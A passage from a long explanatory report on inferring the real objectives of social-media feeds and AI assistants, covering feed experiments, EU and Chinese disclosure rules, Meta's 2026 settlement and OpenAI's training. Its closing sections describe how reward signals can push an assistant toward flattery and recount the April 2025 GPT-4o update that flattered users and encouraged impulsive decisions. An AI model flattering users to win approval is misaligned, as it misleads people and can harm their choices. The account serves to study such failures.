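| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Average comments per post | 145 | 722 |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
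| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

A score built on engagement would likely produce the gap in likes and comments. Some of the gap may exist only because the newest posts have had little time to collect likes.

### The dispute over Meta's 2020 experiments

Before this, the largest experiments on feeds had detected no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. They reported in 2023 that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but showed no detectable change in their attitudes or their dislike of the other party. Related experiments that reduced reshares or posts from like-minded sources had similar results.

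Critics argued in 2024 that Meta had taken temporary measures against misinformation around the election, while the chronological-feed experiment was running. If so, the researchers compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm, and their result is weaker evidence about the ordinary one. Academics who depend on a company's cooperation are especially vulnerable to this problem, but independent researchers face it too. Gauthier and colleagues note that X could have changed its ranking during their seven-week study without their knowing.

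Their own results on X suggest a simpler explanation for the lack of change at Meta, which is that the academics only turned the algorithm off, after it had already influenced people. Turning it off on X didn't change opinions either. The Meta result therefore doesn't establish that its algorithm had never influenced anyone. X and Facebook may also differ. In a commentary that Beckwith quotes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that findings about one platform may not apply to another, or to the same platform four years later.

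### Re-ranking X from the outside

Switching users between two feeds tests only the two options that X provides. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested others in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025). They wrote a browser extension that intercepted the For You feed, sent it to a server that reordered the posts, and displayed the result. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), their preprint, reports that this added about three seconds to the feed's initial loading time.

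The researchers wanted to know whether hostile political posts increase affective polarization, the dislike of people in the other party as distinct from disagreement with their policies. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. About a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment met this definition.

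The 1,256 participants were US users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For the first three days, the extension only monitored their feeds. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added extra hostile posts to other people's, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. Everyone rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

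| Change to the feed | Effect on exposure to hostile posts | Warmth toward the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 degrees | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Hostile posts added | +23% | −2.5 degrees | −4.8 to −0.2 |

These figures are from the preprint, and the published article also gives shifts of more than two degrees in both directions. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but a survey after the experiment found no difference in their emotions.

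Most participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the order of posts affects how people feel about their opponents, but it isn't evidence that X arranges posts for that purpose. The researchers tested their own rankings, and X's employees may never have considered hostility when they set the weights.

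### Five other rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on a larger scale. It tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 participants. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers, and the team picked the other two, which Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded.

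| Ranking | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Recommended posts in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
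| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings |

Several of these resemble what a reader might expect from the platforms' missions. Diverse Approval would have suited a company that wanted to "bring the world closer together", and ranking insults lower would have suited one that wanted to protect the public conversation.

The effects were small. Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Individually, only Add News and the ranking that moved toxic posts down had a statistically significant effect on polarization. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly more bad experiences on the platforms.

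People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The paper's subtitle refers to less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", which fits X better than the other two. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the researchers couldn't change what people saw on their phones. Far fewer people answered the last survey than the first, although those who dropped out didn't differ significantly from the rest.

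Researchers can also avoid the problem of unknown weights by building the feeds themselves. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment on the social network Bluesky in which researchers assigned 2,000 US partisans to one of three custom feeds for eight weeks. One was engagement-based and imitated the feeds of the major platforms, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. The researchers know exactly what their engagement feed rewards, but their findings apply to X or Facebook only as far as the imitation is accurate.

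### What a feed is built to raise and what it amplifies

Experiments by outsiders can occasionally rule out a claim about an objective. If X had tuned its ranking to keep people on the site for as long as possible, almost any outside change should have shortened their visits. Stray and colleagues made five changes, and on average people stayed longer. This is evidence that X was not maximizing time, at least on desktop computers in late 2024. Time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit, as one would expect if their rankings were already tuned for time, but rankings tuned for many other objectives would also produce those drops.

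Outsiders can measure an effect much more easily than they can infer the intention behind it. The For You feed's tilt toward conservative posts in 2023 could have been deliberate or a by-product of the replies such posts drew, and the saved feeds would look the same either way. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar tilt after Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. That makes Musk less likely to have caused the tilt, though he could still have strengthened it.

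The fall in posts from news outlets is just as ambiguous. X may have wanted to keep people from leaving through links, or people may like and reply to headlines less often than other posts. To separate these explanations, an auditor could check whether news still ranked lower than other posts with similar numbers of likes and replies. The audit would have the same limit as Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay's comparison of Amazon's brands, because X's model uses data that outsiders don't have.

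An audit's result also depends on its baseline. A chronological feed, which auditors often treat as neutral, favors accounts that post often and includes only accounts the user follows. Milli and colleagues point out that people follow many of those accounts because the algorithm once showed them. People also post what they have learned does well under the algorithm. Both feeds could therefore become angrier over the years while the difference between them stayed the same, and an audit comparing them would miss the change.

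### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

One response to these difficulties is to ignore intentions. The British management consultant Stafford Beer coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". Wikipedia's *The purpose of a system is what it does* quotes him as saying there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do "what it constantly fails to do". Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting by assuming that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce. This rule appeals to people who distrust mission statements.

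In April 2025, Scott Alexander criticized the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that, taken literally, it implies that a cancer hospital's purpose is to cure two-thirds of its patients and that the New York bus system's purpose is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital is trying to cure all its patients but can't always succeed, and the buses emit carbon dioxide because they burn fuel to carry people.

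An algorithm has hundreds of effects, and the slogan that a system's purpose is what it does gives no way to tell which effect explains the others. Applied to X's feed in 2023, the slogan would imply that the feed's purpose included promoting entertainers, showing people fewer headlines, and making Zelensky less popular, but only among people who had previously used a chronological feed.

In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a weaker version of the slogan that many of his readers defended. If a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, perhaps the people in charge care more about another purpose that it does achieve. Alexander agrees that this explanation deserves consideration but objects to presenting it as the only one, as the slogan does.

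The weaker version is useful because it considers how people respond to a failure. If New York's buses emitted half as much carbon dioxide, no engineer would try to restore the old level, but if they carried half as many passengers, the city would look for the fault. By the same reasoning, an auditor who wants to know whether X's feed is for outrage or for replies should ask which of the two X would try to restore if it fell.

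Outsiders can apply this test only when they know that a company was aware of an effect, had a way to change it, and decided whether to do so. Facebook's decision about rewarding expected reshares meets those conditions. An audit of people's feeds could have detected the false material and perhaps linked it to reshares, but outsiders learned only from Haugen's documents that Facebook had tested a remedy and what it was unwilling to give up for it.

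## What laws, settlements and financial reports make companies disclose

The public has Haugen's documents only because one employee copied them, and lawsuits open a company's files only after someone claims harm. Some disclosure is more routine. The European Union and China both require platforms to explain their recommender systems, and US securities law requires listed companies to report where their money comes from. Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states also gives an auditor access to the company's systems.

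### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and Amazon's store. These companies have five duties that bear on ranking:

| Duty | Who sees the result |
|---|---|
| Explain the main parameters of each recommender in the terms of service | Everyone |
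| Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling | Users |
| Assess each year the risks that the service poses to society | Regulators, then the public in edited form |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Regulators, then the public in edited form |
| Give data to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | The researchers |

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules.

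The first duty comes closest to requiring a company to disclose an objective. Article 27 of the Act requires the company to state which criteria matter most in deciding what a user sees, and the reasons for their relative importance. It doesn't require the company to disclose the weights, the training objective or the launch metrics, so a company can comply without explaining what its ranking is meant to achieve.

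### What TikTok's parameters reveal

TikTok's help page *How TikTok recommends content*, an example of such an explanation, lists three groups of factors: what users do (liking, sharing, commenting, watching a video in full or skipping it), information about the video (such as sounds and hashtags) and information about the user (such as language and location). According to the page, actions such as time spent watching generally weigh more than other factors for most users.

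This page is more useful than TikTok's mission because it shows that watching matters a lot. But it lists only inputs, and TikTok could use those to predict either how long people will watch a video or whether they will later say they enjoyed it. The leaked document from TikTok's engineers was clearer about the score, which includes predicted playtime, and about the goal of adding daily users.

Even a reader with both documents couldn't predict which of two videos would rank higher. Suppose each second of playtime is worth 1 point, and TikTok expects a user to watch video A for 20 seconds and video B for 12. It also predicts a 1% chance of a like for A and 10% for B.

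| Points for a like | Score of A | Score of B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.5 | 17 | A |
| 100 | 21 | 22 | B |

Playtime makes up more than half of every score in the table, so in both cases TikTok could truthfully tell users that watching counts more than liking.

The option without profiling is also informative, because people can compare it with the ordinary feed. Engagement may still affect what it shows, though. TikTok's non-personalized For You feed shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so what a user sees still depends on other people's engagement.

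Companies can also make the option tedious to use. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the personalized feed after they had chosen a non-personalized one. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice. Switching people back is some evidence that Meta preferred the personalized feed, since a company indifferent to the choice would have had little reason to keep reversing it. The design doesn't show whether Meta wanted the extra viewing time or believed that people liked that feed better.

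### Risk assessments, audits and researchers' requests

In a risk assessment, a company has to consider how its recommender could contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content, damage to elections or public debate, and serious effects on people's physical and mental well-being, and describe what it does about them. The company writes the assessment itself, so it can repeat the mission claims that the assessment is meant to test. X's 2025 assessment, for example, included its mission of protecting the public conversation.

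An auditor checks this work and issues an opinion on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. The company must give the auditor access to the relevant data and premises, so the auditor can compare the published parameters with the real system, which almost no other outsider can do. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and it may remove confidential information before publishing the report. The auditor also assesses whether the company complied with the Act, so a feed trained only to maximize watch time could get a positive opinion on Article 27 if its maker described the parameters accurately.

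Vetted researchers may eventually learn more, because they can request non-public data that they need to study risks to society in the EU. The Commission's detailed rules, which took effect on October 29, 2025, list A/B test results as one kind of data they can request. The trade-off test needs those results. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and it may well raise that objection to sharing experiment results.

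### Enforcement against X, TikTok and Meta

The Commission issued its first fine under the Act on December 5, 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts X had verified, that its public archive of ads didn't meet the Act's standards, and that X had obstructed researchers who wanted public data. None of these findings concerned how X ranks posts. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court.

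The Commission has investigated X's ranking separately. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it. A year later it extended the investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok. The Commission can therefore obtain material that X left out of its code releases, such as the reasons for a change, but it doesn't have to publish what it gets.

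The Commission examined design more closely in its case against TikTok. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalized recommender made TikTok addictive, and that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risk. It said the company gave too little weight to signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok might have to turn off infinite scroll after a time, introduce effective breaks, and change its recommender. TikTok called the Commission's account false and without merit.

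A preliminary finding gives a company the chance to reply before any decision. The finding on TikTok concerns the effects of its design and whether the company addressed them, so the Commission can win without proving that TikTok intended compulsive use. That is enough for a regulator, but it doesn't establish TikTok's revealed objective.

In May 2024 the Commission opened a similar investigation into whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior in children. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that both Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data, which most audits outside the companies' control require.

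### China's filings and Douyin's formula

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on March 1, 2022, require a company to publish its recommender's basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms. The EU's Article 27 doesn't mention purpose, so the Chinese requirement, as written, covers the objective more directly. The rules also require companies to offer either an option that isn't tailored to the individual or an easy way to turn recommendations off, and they prohibit algorithms that lead users into addiction.

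Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. A filing includes the type of algorithm, where the company uses it, and a self-assessment of the system. The regulator published a first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022, including the one used by Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. It publishes a short summary of each filing but not the self-assessment.

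A purpose that a company writes for such a summary can be as vague as a mission. Douyin's most specific disclosure came later, after the regulator had started a campaign in November 2024 against problems with platforms' algorithms. In 2025 Douyin opened a website about its recommender and published a simplified formula:

priority of a video = predicted probabilities of user actions × value weights of those actions

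Douyin explained that its models predict behavior directly, with little use of labels for people or videos, and that the system adds up the value of the predicted actions. X publishes the same kind of score, and TikTok's engineers described one in the leaked document. Like TikTok, Douyin left out the weight given to each action.

Chinese rules also specify what companies should promote. Recommenders have to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", and platforms should show such material in prominent places, including home pages and lists of trending topics. An outsider could therefore use the law to predict something about a Chinese feed that they couldn't predict from the company's mission. But the rules, like the German treaty on public broadcasting, don't set how much of this material to show.

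### The August 2026 consent judgment

Meta and the states settled through a consent judgment, a court order that both sides agree to and a judge can enforce. They reached it in the second week of a trial in which four states were seeking roughly $200 billion, according to *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed it on August 26, the day the parties filed it.

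Reports of the settlement's cost differ mainly because they count different things. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) gives a maximum of $17.2 billion, citing the exhibits to the judgment. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* gives a maximum of $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, plus a separate Texas agreement worth more than $1 billion. JURIST's two amounts add up to the $18 billion that Meta announced.

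Meta will pay about $12.7 billion of the $18 billion over ten years whatever its competitors do. It will owe the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a nighttime block and age checks, and each pay a matching sum.

Meta doesn't admit wrongdoing. In the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which asked the judge to approve the deal, the two sides recorded that Meta disputed the claims and maintained that it had acted reasonably and lawfully at all times. The judgment is therefore not a finding that Meta built its apps to be addictive. It is useful as evidence because of what it will let people inspect and which changes Meta agreed to.

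### Time limits and the feed option

Users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, including time on any second accounts that Meta detects. The apps will also block them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Direct messages are exempt. Meta (2026) also promised prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use and at 60 and 90 minutes in a day. The product changes are due within six months.

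These defaults are much stronger than the voluntary tools that Meta's staff had described as "proof points", because a teenager can't dismiss them. But they don't change Meta's ranking incentives below the limit. Suppose three teenagers spend 30, 60 and 200 minutes a day on the apps, and Meta finds a ranking change that adds 10% to everyone's time.

| | Teenager 1 | Teenager 2 | Teenager 3 | Total |
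|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, old ranking | 30 | 60 | 200 | 290 |
| No limit, new ranking | 33 | 66 | 220 | 319 |
| Two-hour limit, old ranking | 30 | 60 | 120 | 210 |
| Two-hour limit, new ranking | 33 | 66 | 120 | 219 |

The limit helps the heaviest user a great deal. It also cuts the new ranking's gain from 29 minutes to 9, but an A/B test would still favor the new ranking. A two-hour limit also would not prevent the rise in average use set out in Meta's 2022 milestones for Instagram.

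The limit will tighten if YouTube and TikTok sign up. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes the stricter limit as one hour a day, while Meta describes it as one hour per app. Under Meta's wording, a teenager who splits the time evenly between Facebook and Instagram would still have two hours, and only teenagers who spend more than an hour on one app would lose time.

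The settlement also covers the feed, although Gonzalez Rogers had limited the states' claims to features other than ranking. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems don't personalize and keep it as their default. Meta must remind them of the option from time to time, and parents can require it. The California Attorney General describes the ordinary feed as one that targets teenagers with content "aimed to keep them endlessly scrolling", which is an accusation about its objective. Meta says only that the alternative isn't personalized. By agreeing to offer it, Meta accepted that some teenagers may scroll less, but it conceded nothing about why it built the ordinary feed.

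Few teenagers may leave the personalized feed, since it remains the default unless they or a parent change it. Companies at the Partnership on AI workshop reported that very few users adjust a control. Meta chose, or at least secured, a change to ranking that is optional and a change to time spent that applies by default, and defaults affect far more people.

### The auditor and the research foundation

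An independent auditor will have access to relevant data, systems, records and staff at Meta, except legally privileged material. The auditor will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general and can raise concerns with them directly, and the public will get summaries. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key but imperfect part of the deal. New Mexico's court order from earlier in August has no equivalent.

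The auditor's job is to test whether Meta complies with the agreement, including whether the two-hour limit works and whether the alternative feed is free of personalization. The job doesn't include finding out what the personalized feed optimizes, because no term of the agreement restricts that. The auditor may well come across ranking documents, but a summary for the public doesn't have to discuss them. Meta says the yearly reviews will last five years, while most of the terms last ten.

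The judgment also sets up an independent foundation to study teenagers' well-being using data Meta provides from consenting users. Its researchers could link what teenagers saw to how they felt, which Meta's outside critics have rarely been able to do. Teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't, and the heaviest users may be the least willing. The announced terms don't guarantee access to Meta's own experiments or the decisions that followed them, which would be better evidence of the feed's objective.

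### The bar on misleading statements

An injunction will also bar Meta from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. If it advertises a time limit that teenagers can easily evade, the states can go back to court without first proving a general scheme to deceive. This makes Meta's specific safety claims stronger evidence than before, because a false one would now carry greater legal risk.

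The bar probably doesn't cover the mission, since "the future of human connection" doesn't describe a safety feature. It may also not cover Antigone Davis's denial that Meta builds its products to hold people's attention for longer, since that was a claim about design in general. Private individuals can't use the judgment to sue over a violation, but they and schools keep their own claims, so other courts may still examine Meta's past statements.

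### Features or the business model

The strongest criticism of the settlement is that it leaves Meta's underlying business practices alone. The Center for Digital Democracy (2026), a US advocacy group, welcomed the new protections but objected that they apply to features and not "the engine that drives them". The group sees designs that hold young people's attention as an intended result of the advertising business model. It calculated that each year's payment comes to about ten days of Meta's profit, too little to change the company's behavior. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) makes the related objection that the data practices behind the harms still need attention.

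The Center for Digital Democracy is right that no term changes what Meta earns from an extra minute of a teenager's time below the limit. But the group assumes that advertising explains the design. Public broadcasters also train recommenders on viewing data, so removing Meta's ads might change the ranking less than the group expects. Removing the ads would also remove a reason for Meta to resist change, but this matters more for decisions about launches than for the choice of a training objective.

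Meta's announcement presented the agreement as a continuation of its work for parents and teenagers and did not address the advertising argument. Meta mainly argued that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, so the rules will work only if YouTube and TikTok adopt them. That may be true, but a company that expected to lose viewing time to its competitors would also want them to follow the same rules. Calvert notes that common rules would reduce Meta's disadvantage. The $5.3 billion condition is consistent with both protecting teenagers and protecting Meta's competitive position, because Meta pays the extra money only if its competitors accept similar limits.

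Calvert lists complaints from the opposite side that age checks threaten privacy and anonymity, that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them, and that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation".

### What Meta tells its investors

Annual reports and earnings calls are aimed at investors, who want to know what makes money. A listed company can face lawsuits and penalties if it misleads them about something important. Meta reported $196.2 billion of advertising revenue in 2025, nearly 98% of its $201.0 billion total. Its annual reports also warn that revenue could suffer if people use its products less, and its mission statement doesn't mention either fact.

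According to the same results, Meta showed 12% more ads in 2025 than in 2024 and charged 9% more per ad on average, which together give advertising revenue growth of about 22% (1.12 × 1.09). More than half of that growth therefore came from showing more ads. An outsider can't tell from these figures how much of the increase in ads came from new users, longer sessions or more ads per minute.

Executives give some of this information on earnings calls. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that better recommendations had raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in the second quarter. In October he credited them with a further 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, Meta's text-based app. In January 2026 Susan Li, the finance chief, said changes made in the fourth quarter had raised views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook by 7% and brought in more revenue than any other quarter's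 Facebook launches in the past two years.

These calls are among the best public clues to Meta's launch metrics. A company needs something like an A/B test to credit a ranking change with a 5% rise in time spent, so Meta evidently measures time when it tests its recommenders. Li connected a set of launches to views and then to revenue. The calls don't contradict Zuckerberg's 2024 statement to Congress about team goals, but they make it hard to believe that time spent has little influence on which changes Meta keeps.

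Earnings calls have their own bias because investors reward growth. Executives have less reason to mention that they accepted a loss of viewing time to improve people's experience, although Zuckerberg did so in 2018. Executives also choose which figures to report each quarter. In July 2025 Zuckerberg reported the effect of recommendations on Instagram, but in October he instead reported Instagram's year-over-year growth in video viewing, which could have had many causes.

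In August 2026 Meta told investors to expect a charge of about $10 billion in the third quarter for the settlement and otherwise left its forecasts unchanged. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce the limits, so the unchanged forecasts don't show that the limits will have little effect on viewing time. Its 2027 results will be the first full-year figures to include their effect, and those figures will combine teenagers with everyone else unless Meta chooses to report teenagers separately.

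## Whether AI labs' missions predict how their assistants are trained

Unlike Meta's apps, ChatGPT carried no ads until February 2026. When OpenAI announced the ads, it promised not to optimize for time spent. Checking such a promise is harder than studying a feed, because an assistant writes its own answers instead of choosing among other people's posts. Outsiders therefore have no ranked list to inspect and have to find out what the lab rewarded in training.

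### How an assistant gets its objective

A lab starts with a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages of training. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate ideal answers from people or other models. It then gives the model prompts, scores its answers, and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

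The scores come from several sources. A program can check a math answer or run a piece of code, so for those tasks a lab can reward verified success. No program can check advice about a difficult boss that way, so labs use a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers ask raters to compare two answers to the same prompt, and commonly fit the reward model to the formula

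P(rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. An AI model can also take the raters' place and compare answers against written guidelines. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, introduced this method in 2022 as constitutional AI.

Training can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong bias in the model. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. By the formula, the flattering answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Labs usually subtract a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. If the starting model flattered half the time, the model that does best under this objective flatters with odds of 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model gives the flattering answer about 98% of the time.

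### Where the mission and the guidelines fit

In the five-level scheme from the opening section, a lab's mission is a company goal and its mix of reward signals is a training objective. An assistant has no ranking score for its answers, although the system that picks its ads needs one. Written guidelines have no fixed level. They affect a model only if the lab turns them into example answers, instructions for raters, or tests the model must pass before launch.

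OpenAI publishes its guidelines as the Model Spec. The first draft, announced in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), listed "Benefit humanity" among its objectives, which closely matched the company's mission. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* described benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI instead wants its models to follow a chain of command, in which its firmest rules take priority over developers' instructions, which take priority over users'. It argues that a model obeying only the instructions it judged good for society would put the company in charge of settling moral questions for everyone.

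By OpenAI's own account, ChatGPT is not supposed to work out what benefits humanity and then do it, though a reader might infer this from the company's mission. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the guidelines if it first insists on an ethical justification. The mission doesn't help with this case and might even suggest the wrong answer.

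The guidelines are therefore much better than the mission at predicting what OpenAI wants from a model, but they are less useful for finding out how it trains one. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out the details of training. The document also covers behavior planned for up to about three months ahead, so parts of it may not describe current models. The same post introduced tests of how well models follow the guidelines, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes. OpenAI, which is testing its own products here, reports that its newer models do better and attributes a small part of the gain to judging old models by recent rules.

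### The October 2026 revision

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

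Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He writes that few people would object to the five values, but that they often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons. Such examples don't help a reader predict what the model should do when honesty and care conflict. OpenAI also cut back a section called "Love humanity", which it treated as a matter of style. Mowshowitz would have given the section more prominence.

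Labs are free to decide what their model specs say. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish these documents and that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that by mistake made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had designed the default personality to "reflect our mission".

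The update included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A user has decided to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model can either raise the risks or praise their courage. The primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, but the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one.

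| Weight on thumbs-up | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | Candid |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | Flattering |

The mission and the guidelines are the same in all three rows, but the flattering answer scores higher once the weight passes 0.5. An outsider would need the weights of OpenAI's real signals to predict which answer ChatGPT learned to give, and OpenAI has not published them.

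OpenAI's tests before launch gave conflicting results. Its offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. But some of the expert testers who try each model by hand thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it.

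OpenAI went with its metrics when they conflicted with its testers' judgment. The testers were assessing, among other things, whether the model was following the Model Spec, so this comes close to the trade-off test. The company later called its decision "the wrong call". It had taken users' approval as a sign that the model was serving them well, which is the error that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users.

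OpenAI corrected this quickly. Users had been posting examples of the flattery online, and on the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This counts in OpenAI's favor, since the model it withdrew had done well in its A/B test, although keeping a widely mocked product would also have been bad for business.

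OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also changed how it uses feedback. In its first account, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It hasn't published how much weight it now gives thumbs ratings.

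### Daily users and return visits

In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times reported that people in the A/B test had been more likely to come back daily to the version OpenAI chose, and that the team responsible for the model's behavior had found that version did too much to keep conversations going. They also described an internal memo from October 2025, six months after the episode, that set a team target of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was telling the public at the time that it had other priorities.

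In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return "daily, weekly, or monthly", and that it hopes people who find ChatGPT useful will subscribe for the long term.

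The memo doesn't contradict that statement, because someone who gets a good answer in two minutes every morning is as much a daily user as someone who talks for three hours. Return visits are probably a better proxy for usefulness than minutes. But TikTok's engineers and Kuaishou also measured return visits, and by the Times' account, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did better on that measure. A person may come back because the last answer solved a problem or because the assistant always agrees with them, and both visits look the same in the data.

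The Model Spec has a section called "No other objectives". OpenAI describes it as a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is far more specific than the company's mission, but the word "non-beneficial" weakens it, because OpenAI decides which time on the site is beneficial.

### Ads in ChatGPT

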